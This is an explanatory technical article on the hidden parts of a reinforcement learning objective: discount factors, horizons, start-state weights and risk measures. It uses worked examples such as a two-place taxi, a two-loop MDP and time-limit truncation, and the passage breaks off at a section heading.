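# Discount factors, horizons and risk measures as hidden parts of a reinforcement learning objective

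## What an RL objective contains besides the reward function

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used RL to build champion Go programs, and developers now use it to fine-tune language models.

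The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards, and it is only part of an RL objective. The designer also has to decide how to add up the rewards and compare the totals. A reward now may count for more than the same reward a thousand steps later, or for exactly as much. The sum may stop at some point or go on forever. Some starting situations may matter more than others. And since the same behaviour can turn out well on one run and badly on the next, the designer has to decide how to compare one spread of totals with another. Two designers who use the same reward function can therefore set their agents different problems by making these decisions differently.

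### A taxi with two places to wait

The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s, a)$. Most definitions add a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so any history that matters has to be part of the state.

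Suppose a driverless taxi is either in town or at the airport. At each step it can *work*, which means taking fares where it is, or *drive* to the other place, which takes one step and earns nothing. Work in town earns 1 per step. Work at the airport earns 4 or 0 with equal probability, depending on whether a long fare turns up, so it averages 2 per step.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the Town policy works in town and drives back whenever the taxi is at the airport, while the Airport policy works at the airport and drives there whenever the taxi is in town. Starting in town, the Town policy collects a reward of 1 at every step. The Airport policy collects 0 for the drive and then an irregular sequence of 4s and 0s.

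The return is the total from one run, with whatever weights the objective sets. It may be the plain sum of the rewards, or it may be the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when a run starts in $s$ and the agent follows $\pi$. Under the Town policy, being in town is worth 1 now plus $\gamma$ times the worth of being in town one step later. So $V = 1 + \gamma V$, which gives $V = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The same reasoning fills in the rest:

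| Start | Value of the Town policy | Value of the Airport policy |
|---|---|---|
| Town | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Airport | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | $2/(1-\gamma)$ |

If the taxi works in separate shifts, each starting afresh, the task is episodic and each shift is an episode. A task with no natural end is continuing. For continuing tasks it helps to know a policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Suppose that at each step the taxi drives off with probability 1/4 if it is in town and 1/2 if it is at the airport. In the long run the trips in the two directions must balance, so the taxi spends two thirds of its steps in town and one third at the airport. Its average reward per step is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = \tfrac{5}{6}$.

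The taxi example's two states fit in a table, but a real taxi with cameras has far more states than any table could hold. Practitioners therefore use function approximation, which represents the policy or the value function with a limited set of parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. Some policies then cannot be represented. As an extreme example, if the taxi's policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of driving, and uses it in both places, no value of $p$ produces the Town policy or the Airport policy.

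### Same rewards, opposite rankings

The reward function alone does not determine whether the Town policy is better than the Airport policy. Changing just the discount factor, the horizon or the risk measure can change which policy is better.

Changing the discount factor alone can change which policy is optimal. For a taxi that starts in town and never stops, the table gives a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for Town and $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ for Airport, so Town is better when $\gamma$ is below one half and Airport is better when it is above.

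The length of the shift is also part of the objective. Without discounting, over a shift of $T$ steps that starts in town, Town earns $T$ and Airport earns $2(T-1)$ on average. Town therefore earns more in a one-step shift, the two tie at two steps, and Airport earns more in any longer shift.

With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.4, the better policy depends on the starting state. Starting in town, the Town policy is worth 1.67 and the Airport policy 1.33. Starting at the airport, Town is worth 0.67 and Airport 3.33. Under the standard definition, given in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), one policy is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. This is a partial order, and it doesn't rank these two policies. We can rank them by weighting the starting states. Town then has the higher expected return only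 if more than eight in nine shifts begin in town. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, likewise say that the reward function and the discounting order policies "given a start-state distribution". The usual notation leaves that distribution implicit in the expectation.

People can often ignore the start-state distribution. In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy is best from every state at once, and anyone who can find that policy doesn't need to weight the start states. At $\gamma = 0.4$, for example, the taxi should work wherever it is. With function approximation, the policies the agent can represent may not include one that is best from every state. Suppose the taxi must drive with the same probability $p$ in both places, and set $\gamma$ to 0.9. Always working ($p = 0$) is worth 10 from town and 20 from the airport, while driving one step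 in ten ($p = 0.1$) is worth about 11.9 from town and 15.1 from the airport. The better of these two choices depends on where the taxi starts.

The remaining choice is how to treat the spread of totals. On a three-step shift from town, the Town policy earns 3 for certain. The Airport policy spends a step driving and then has two chances at a long fare, so it earns 0 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/2 and 8 with probability 1/4. Its mean is 4, so a designer who ranks policies by their mean prefers Airport. Ranking them by the mean of their worst quarter of runs favors Town, because Airport earns 0 in those runs and Town still earns 3.

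Knox gives an example from autonomous driving. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50, which orders the three outcomes as a person would. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, while the person in Knox's example would rather stay parked. The designer could fix this by setting the return for a crash below −90, or by keeping the returns and replacing the expectation with a more risk-averse criterion.

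### The objective as one formula

All four decisions fit into a single expression for the score $J$ of a policy:

$$J(\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{risk rule}}\Bigg[\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\;\underbrace{w_t}_{\text{time weight}} r_t \;\;\Bigg|\;\; \underbrace{s_0 \sim \mu}_{\text{start weights}},\; \pi \Bigg], \qquad T = \text{stopping point}$$

Here $w_t$ multiplies the reward at step $t$. The stopping point $T$ may be a fixed number, infinity or, in an episodic task, the random moment at which the episode ends. The distribution $\mu$ weighs the starting states, and $\rho$ turns the distribution of totals into one number. Filling the slots in different ways produces the familiar criteria:

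| Criterion | $w_t$ | $T$ | $\mu$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted | $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma < 1$ | infinity | any distribution | expectation |
| Finite-horizon total | 1 | a fixed number of steps | any distribution | expectation |
| Average reward | $1/T$ | the limit as $T$ grows | any distribution; often drops out | expectation |
| Risk-sensitive | 1 or $\gamma^t$ | finite, or infinite with discounting | any distribution | a risk measure |

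A risk measure is a rule that reduces a distribution of returns to one number. Besides the expectation, common choices are conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of a fixed share of the outcomes taken from the bottom, such as the worst 5%, and the entropic risk measure, which uses exponential utility to penalise spread.

The average reward is independent of the starting state only when the policy's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on it. The Town policy averages 1 and the Airport policy 2 from either place, but a taxi that always works where it stands averages 1 or 2 depending on where it starts. Whether one averages over starting states drawn from $\mu$ before or after applying $\rho$ matters when $\rho$ is a risk measure, but not when it is an expectation. Suppose the taxi starts in either place with equal probability and works for one step. The formula above pools all the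 runs, so the worst quarter has a mean of 0. Taking the worst quarter for each starting place and then averaging the two means would give 0.5.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) similarly separate the reward function from the objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environment contains states, actions, transitions and a starting distribution, and they call anything that ranks all the policies in that environment an "objective specification". A reward function paired with a discount factor is one of many such specifications.

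A designer can often express the same preference through either the reward function or the other slots. Zhao describes a navigation task that gives a reward of +1 on reaching the goal. Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry, because it gets the same return whenever it arrives. With discounting, each extra step reduces the return, so the agent should arrive quickly, but the reward function alone doesn't show this preference. Knox instead puts the preference in the reward function, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, which makes the return minus the travel time.

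### Why these choices stay hidden

RL papers describe the reward function at length but seldom justify the rest of the objective. The discount factor $\gamma$ typically sits in a configuration file next to the learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains agents to tune a genetic algorithm, calls 0.99 "the default discount factor". *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that practitioners set $\gamma$ very close to 1. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) gives the standard range as 0.9 to 0.99. The effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter under discounting, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this range corresponds to horizons of 10 to 100 steps.

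The tractography study, which applies RL to tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, used a grid search to choose $\gamma$ along with its other settings. Most of its agents used a value between 0.5 and 0.85, which gives an effective horizon of two to seven steps. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) likewise says that finding a suitable discount factor is often a matter of trial and error. A designer who searches this way must already have another measure for comparing the resulting agents, and that measure has a better claim to be the objective than the discounted sum.

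When papers give a reason for discounting, it tends to be mathematical. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces $\gamma$ to keep an infinite sum bounded. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the discounted sum cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The sum is already bounded when an episode is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, but the same thesis notes that practitioners often discount there too. Zhao gives a practical reason, which is that training with neural networks is generally more stable at a lower $\gamma$ than at $\gamma = 1$, even when the task involves no discounting.

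The other parts of the objective receive even less comment. The stopping point may be a cap on episode length, which Zhao explains that engineers add to keep the agent from getting stuck in uninteresting parts of the state space. The simulator's reset procedure determines the starting distribution. The risk rule appears only as the E, for expectation, in front of the sum of rewards. Knox and co-workers examined ten papers on RL for autonomous driving in detail and found that nine omitted parts of the problem specification, which the group had to get by writing to the papers' authors. That count covers the whole specification, including rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about discounts and horizons.

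Researchers disagree about whether the discount factor is part of the objective. In the course notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) distinguishes $\gamma$ from a robot's sampling interval and writes that "The discount factor is part of the objective". Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, take the opposite view for continuing problems. They treat the average reward as the goal and discounted values as a means of reaching it, so $\gamma$ is "not part of the problem but an algorithm parameter". They also look forward to algorithms that change $\gamma$ during an agent's lifetime, which would make little sense if each change altered the agent's goal.

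*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Methods in Character Animation* (2022) compares the two readings of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ belongs to the MDP, the designer's true objective is the discounted sum, whereas if it belongs to the learner, the true objective is the undiscounted total and discounting only helps training. The survey calls the readings mostly equivalent for optimisation but adds that the choice may matter for value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates the two roles in its notation. Its MDP includes a starting distribution but no $\gamma$, and a separate "evaluation discount factor" defines the quantity to estimate. Zhao would ideally take $\gamma$ from the task, but concedes that deep RL practice has made this less clear-cut.

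Some researchers dispute whether discounting defines an objective at all. Those who do include $\gamma$ in the objective still have to justify why a fixed value describes what anyone wants. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, grants that fixed discounting has worked for specific tasks with well-defined goals, such as games, but points out that nobody had shown it to be suitable for general use, for instance as a model of human preferences.

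## How the discount factor changes the best policy

A fixed discount factor determines how much later rewards count relative to sooner ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for 0.35, and one a hundred steps from now counts for less than 0.00003. Designers rarely pick these numbers directly, so it helps to translate γ into a length of time.

The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², …, so a reward of 1 per step forever, with discounting, gives the same return as a reward of 1 per step for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps without discounting. For γ close to 1, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so it isn't a sharp cut-off.

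The half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much, is often easier to reason with. Solving $\gamma^h = 1/2$ gives

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}.$$

The first $h$ steps also carry half of the total weight, since the weights from step $h$ onwards add up to $\gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Steps until a reward counts for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
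| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 4,603 |

Small changes in γ have a large effect on the effective horizon when γ is near 1. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens it only from 2 steps to 2.5.

### Steps and seconds

These figures are all in steps, and the designer also chooses how long a step lasts. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a discounting half-life of 6.9 seconds. If the designer doubles the rate and leaves γ alone, the half-life drops to 3.4 seconds. To keep the old horizon, the designer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995, so that two short steps discount by as much as one long step did.

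Forgetting this correction can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the taxi example from the previous section, starting in town with γ = 0.6, the Town policy is worth 2.5 and the Airport policy 3. If each step is cut in half, the drive to the airport takes two steps, and work earns 0.5 per step in town and an average of 1 at the airport. If γ stays at 0.6, Town is worth $0.5/(1-0.6) = 1.25$ and Airport is worth $0.6^2/(1-0.6) = 0.9$, so the taxi should now stay in town, even though the city and the fares are the same. With the corrected γ = √0.6 ≈ 0.775, Airport is ahead again, at 2.66 against 2.22.

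### γ as a chance of survival

We can also read γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, with later rewards counted in full. The chance that the run is still going at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, so the expected reward from that step is $\gamma^t$ times what it would otherwise be, and adding up the steps gives the discounted return. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes this classic interpretation as "partial termination", in which the agent falls at each step with probability $1-\gamma$ into a state that it can never leave and where it earns nothing.

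If γ is read as the probability of continuing after each step, its value can be right or wrong for a given environment. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down beyond repair at each step, whatever the agent does. Then γ = 0.999 is correct for a designer who cares about total output. If the machine never breaks down, γ = 0.99 makes the agent plan as though each step had a 1% chance of being the last. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) call discounting problematic for environments like this one, which have no inherent notion of discounting.

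A constant discount factor can represent a real risk of the episode ending only if that risk is the same at every step and under every action. If driving is more dangerous than waiting, the danger belongs in the transition probabilities, where the agent can learn to avoid it. If the designer is unsure how large the risk is, averaging over the possible values gives discount weights that are no longer geometric. Hyperbolic discounting is one example.

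Discounting and random termination are also equivalent only in expected return. At γ = 0.9, the Town policy has a discounted return of 10 in every run. With random termination, its undiscounted total averages 10, but one run in ten ends after a single step with a total of 1. A designer who ranks policies by their worst tenth of runs would therefore score Town at 10 with discounting and at 1 with random termination.

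### A small reward now or a larger one later

The discount factor matters most when an agent has to wait for the better option. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a continuing MDP in which only state 0 offers a choice of actions. There, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of +1, or right for a reward of +2 after five time steps.

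Suppose that both routes are loops of five steps that lead back to state 0, with the +1 on the first step of the left loop and the +2 on the fifth step of the right loop. Always going left is worth 1 now plus the same value again five steps later, so $V_L = 1 + \gamma^5 V_L$. The right loop works the same way, except that its reward is four steps further off:

$$V_L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5}, \qquad V_R = \frac{2\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^5}.$$

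Right is better when $2\gamma^4 > 1$, which means γ above about 0.84. (If both loops were a step longer and the +2 still came last, the threshold would be 0.87.)

| γ | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 |
| Reward per step in the long run | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The right loop earns twice as much per step, whatever the value of γ. An agent with γ = 0.8 still goes left each time it returns to state 0, so after a thousand steps it has collected 200 instead of a possible 400. Naik's lecture slides *Demystifying Discounting* (2024) show the same pattern for the example, with left optimal at γ = 0 and right optimal at γ = 0.9.

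When two loops are equally long, a reward twice as large is worth waiting for only if the extra delay is shorter than one half-life, and a reward four times as large only if it is shorter than two. A γ that seems high enough can therefore still be too low. For example, if both loops are 100 steps long and γ is 0.99, the usual default, the +2 lies 99 steps away and counts for 0.74, so the agent goes left.

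In the two-loop MDP, γ determines which loop common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa settle on, because they estimate the discounted value of each action and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate. Naik and colleagues use this example to correct the misunderstanding that γ only affects how fast or how reliably these algorithms learn. They point out that changing γ "actually changes the problem being solved". Every finite MDP has a threshold for γ above which the discounted optimum also earns the most per step (the idea behind Blackwell optimality), but this threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand.

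### A reachable goal that the optimal plan never reaches

In the two-loop example, the agent with the low γ still earns some reward. Discounting can also make an agent abandon its task altogether. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, when they compared RL with robot motion planning. Planners usually minimise a total cost, such as time or energy, added up until the robot reaches its goal.

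Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The robot can move one position up or down, and moving down from 0 leaves it at 0. Each move from position $x$ incurs a penalty of $x+1$. At the goal, the robot can take a termination action, after which it incurs no more penalties. Walking from 0 to the goal incurs a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot could instead stay at 0 by moving down forever, with a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total penalty for staying is infinite, so the robot should walk to the goal.

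With a discount factor the cost of staying put forever is only $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the robot misses the goal whenever

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;<\; 1 + 2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + 4\gamma^3 + 5\gamma^4.$$

| γ | Stay at 0 forever | Walk to the goal | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.43 | stay |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.11 | walk |
| no discounting | infinite | 15 | walk |

The two plans tie at γ ≈ 0.916, where the effective horizon is about twelve steps. The goal is five steps away, so a horizon longer than the task does not guarantee that the robot finishes it.

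At γ = 0.9, the outcome also depends on where the robot starts. From position 2, the total discounted penalty is 10.65 for walking to the goal and 12.9 for retreating to 0, so the robot walks to the goal. From position 1, the penalty is 11.59 for walking and 11 for retreating, so it retreats. A test that always started the robot at position 2 or higher would never reveal the problem.

In Zhao's navigation task, by contrast, the goal carries a reward, and discounting makes the agent hurry. For the same reason, discounting a language model's reward for a correct final answer favours short reasoning. Discounting shrinks later rewards and costs, which gives the agent a reason to bring rewards forward and put costs off. An engineer who replaces a goal bonus with step costs and keeps the same γ may therefore get the opposite behaviour.

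Georgiev and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the goal is reachable but some policy cycles forever, then there are positive costs and a discount factor for which the discounted optimum never reaches the goal. The proof shows that such combinations exist, but not how common they are. The failure requires a route to the goal that costs more per step than the cycle. If every step costs the same, reaching the goal always costs less than cycling forever at any γ between 0 and 1, but the margin can be tiny. With a cost of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a goal a thousand steps away, never arriving costs 100 and arriving costs 99.996, a difference that noise could easily hide from a learning algorithm.

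They grant that a careful choice of discount factor can avoid the trap, and that discounting may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets. They consider discounting a dangerous departure from the real cost in robotics. They prefer to define costs that correspond to physical quantities and to end the run at the goal, which keeps the total cost finite without a discount.

### Training with one discount and judging with another

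Engineers also lower γ for a reason unrelated to how much they value later rewards. When data are scarce, a policy trained with a short horizon can do better on a long-horizon test than one trained with the long horizon itself.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) give an early explanation in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is, from the guidance discount factor, $\gamma$, which the planning algorithm uses. With a perfect model of the environment, setting $\gamma$ below $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ saves computation but can never improve the policy. They study an agent that estimates its model from limited observations and plans as if the estimates were exact.

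An agent can overfit its data by picking a policy that exploits accidents in it. Errors also accumulate over the horizon. If the estimated reward is too high by 0.1 at every step, the estimated value is too high by 1 at γ = 0.9 and by 10 at γ = 0.99.

Their main theoretical idea is to fix the states, actions and rewards, then count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), because the agent just takes the highest immediate reward. The set can only grow as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it includes at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Lowering γ therefore restricts the planner to fewer policies, much as a statistician with few data points might fit a straight line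 instead of a wiggly curve.

They then bound the planning loss, the most that the agent can lose, from any state, by using the policy it computed instead of the true optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the rewards are known and the agent has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

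The first term is the gap between the two effective horizons, and it is zero when γ equals $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second term comes from model error. It grows with γ and the number of candidate policies $|\Pi_\gamma|$, and shrinks as the amount of data $n$ grows. An intermediate γ therefore gives the smallest bound, and that γ rises with $n$.

The formula is more useful for showing how the bound changes with its inputs than for estimating the actual loss. With ten states, two actions, 20 observations of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the bound on the loss from planning at γ = 0.9 and evaluating at γ = 0.99 is above 170 $R_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than 100 $R_{\max}$.

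Jiang and colleagues found in experiments that planning with a lower γ than the one used for evaluation can produce a better policy when data are limited. They generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and for each drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 short runs. They planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every policy at 0.99. The loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate γ. Averaged over all the MDPs, the best γ was far below 0.99 at every data size and rose with the number of runs. They also tested a planner that explores randomly sampled futures on a simulated rock-sampling robot. A medium search depth beat both shallow and deep search, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

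These random MDPs suit short horizons, though. From any state, each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states out of ten, so the agent can get almost anywhere within a few steps, and few decisions have consequences that appear only much later. A low γ would do much more harm in an environment built like the two-loop MDP.

Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γ by cross-validation. The planner computes a policy from one part of the data and scores it, at the evaluation discount, on a model estimated from the rest. On their random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed γ at each data size. They warn that the scores can be biased, since a short-sighted policy may look good in a model estimated from very few observations.

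### What a lower discount does to the estimates

Amit, Meir and Ciosek, in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at agents that learn values directly, without first estimating a model. Their main case is temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate $V(s)$ towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$. A line of algebra rewrites the size of that correction:

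$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s) - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V(s)\right]$$

Here $\gamma_e$ is the evaluation discount. The right-hand side is the correction an agent would make at the full $\gamma_e$, with slightly larger rewards and a smaller learning rate, plus a term that pulls $V(s)$ towards zero, as a penalty on $V(s)^2$ would. Training at 0.9 for an evaluation at 0.99 is the same as training at 0.99 with rewards scaled up by 10% and a penalty of $0.05\,V(s)^2$. Such a penalty is called a regulariser. It makes estimates somewhat less accurate on average but also less dependent on chance.

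They tested this on randomly generated four-by-four grids and averaged the results over 1,000 of them. A lower γ greatly reduced the error when there was little data, but an ordinary penalty on the squared parameters did about as well. Lowering γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another. They also tested simulated robot bodies with up to 200,000 steps of experience, scoring them by the undiscounted total reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with less experience. Because results varied so much between bodies, they recommend searching over γ for each task and amount of data.

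Since the best γ rises with the amount of data, it makes sense to raise γ during training. The agent first learns to pursue rewards that soon follow its actions, which it can do with limited experience, and later learns to pursue more delayed rewards. Amit and colleagues trace such schedules back to work from 1997 and cite OpenAI Five, the system OpenAI built in 2018 to play the video game Dota 2, as a large-scale example.

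Later research applied the idea to offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and can't collect more data. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) connects a lower γ with pessimism, which means planning for an unfavourable model among those that fit the data. It also finds that a lower γ is needed when the data set is small or has poor coverage, although this makes the policy more biased.

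Rathnam and colleagues are more critical of planning at a lower discount. They prove that planning at $\gamma_p$ gives the same optimal policy as planning at the true, higher $\gamma$ in a modified environment. At each step in this environment, the agent has probability $\varepsilon = (\gamma-\gamma_p)/\gamma$ of jumping to a state drawn from a distribution that does not depend on its current state or action. The jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not change which action is best. Planning at 0.9 when the true discount is 0.99 therefore amounts to assuming that the agent cannot influence the outcome of one step in eleven.

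The assumption has the same strength everywhere, which is a problem when the agent has tried some actions much more often than others. In Bayesian terms, mixing in a fixed share $\varepsilon$ is like adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones. With $\varepsilon = 1/11$, an action tried 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary observations, while an action tried ten times gets only one. Prior assumptions should instead have the most influence where data are scarcest. Amit and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem in their own penalty, which barely affects rarely visited states. Rathnam and colleagues set the strength separately for each state and action, and they report that even a uniform prior of fixed size outperformed a lower γ across their test environments.

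### When a lower training discount changes the aim

Training with a lower discount factor is harmless if the resulting policy scores as well under the evaluation criterion as the policy a higher discount factor would have produced. The clearest case is a task in which actions don't affect what comes next, such as choosing which headline to show to each of a series of unrelated visitors. The best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward, so γ = 0 loses nothing. More generally, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of an MDP that limit the loss from a short planning horizon when the model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards and some only on the transitions.

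In the two-loop MDP, an agent trained with γ = 0.8 and evaluated at γ = 0.99 scores 20.4, when it could have scored 39.2. More data won't close this gap, because going left is optimal at γ = 0.8 and the agent has already learned to do so. As the estimates improve, a low γ helps less, but the bias it introduces stays the same size. A γ tuned on a small data set can therefore be wrong for the same task once more data is available.

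Rathnam and colleagues note that reduced or zero planning discount factors are common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly when data are scarce. For example, an app might decide when to send people reminders to walk. Frequent reminders raise today's step count, but after a few weeks some users switch them off. With little data, the team building the app can't estimate that delayed effect well, so planning at γ = 0 may give the better policy even when the team judges it by long-run step counts. If the team leaves γ at zero once it has enough data to estimate the effect, the app will keep sending too many reminders, because its training objective ignores the steps lost later when users switch them off.

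## Finite horizons, time limits and the end of an episode

When rewards count only for a fixed number of steps, the best action in a given state may depend on how many steps remain.

### Working backwards from the last step

Backward induction is the standard way to find the best policy for a fixed number of steps. Let $V_k(s)$ be the most that the agent can expect to earn from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. With no steps left it earns nothing, so $V_0(s) = 0$ in every state. Each further step builds on the one before:

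$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

The result is a best action for every combination of state and steps left.

In the two-loop MDP from the previous section, left pays 1 on its first step, right pays 2 on its fifth, and both lead back to state 0 after five steps. With four steps or fewer left, the agent can't collect the 2, so it should go left. With five or more, both choices bring it back to state 0 at the same time, so it should take the larger reward. Without discounting:

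| Steps left at state 0 | Left now, best play afterwards | Right now, best play afterwards | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | right |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | right |

On a twelve-step run, the best plan is right, right, left, which earns 5. Always going right earns 4, and always going left earns 3. No policy that ignores the time step can average more than 4.

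The time left also affects how much risk is worth taking. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a car stuck in a queue that earns 1 if it reaches an exit in time. At each step, waiting moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because its chance of success is 0.8 instead of 0.5. With two steps left, it should wait first, because waiting and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, while overtaking first succeeds with probability $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

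An agent can follow such a policy only if it knows how much time is left, so the state has to include the time left. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent starts in a safe state and can jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step. On a ten-step run, an agent that doesn't know the time left can do no better than never jumping.

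### True ends and cut-offs

An episode may end because no further reward is possible, or because an engineer wanted to reset the simulator. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used software interface for RL environments, distinguishes *termination*, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from *truncation*, which cuts the episode off after a set time. *Handling Time Limits*, a page in the interface's documentation (Farama Foundation), also counts a deadline as termination if it is part of the task.

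The distinction matters for algorithms that bootstrap, which means using one estimate to update another. Temporal-difference learning, for example, normally moves $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, but when a run stops, the correct target depends on the reason:

| What stops the run | Example | Target for $V(s)$ | Does the agent need a clock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terminal state | The robot reaches its goal | $r$ | No |
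| A deadline in the task | A match ends after 90 minutes | $r$ | Yes |
| A limit set for convenience | The simulator resets after 1,000 steps | $r + \gamma V(s')$ | No |

If an engineer uses the target $r$ at a convenience limit, the agent learns that the future after that point is worth nothing. For example, a taxi that works in town forever earns 1 per step, so at γ = 0.99 its true value is 100. Suppose the simulator cuts each run after 50 steps and the algorithm records each cut as a true end. The taxi can't see the clock, so one in 50 of the updates for the same state leaves out the future. The estimate settles where

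$$V = 1 + \tfrac{49}{50}\,\gamma V,$$

which gives 33.6. The cut-off has the same effect on this estimate as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.97. With a limit of 1,000 steps the estimate would be 91, so long limits do less damage.

The opposite mistake also changes the policy. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later, because the race is over by then. If the programmer marks the finish as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower.

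### What Pardo and colleagues found

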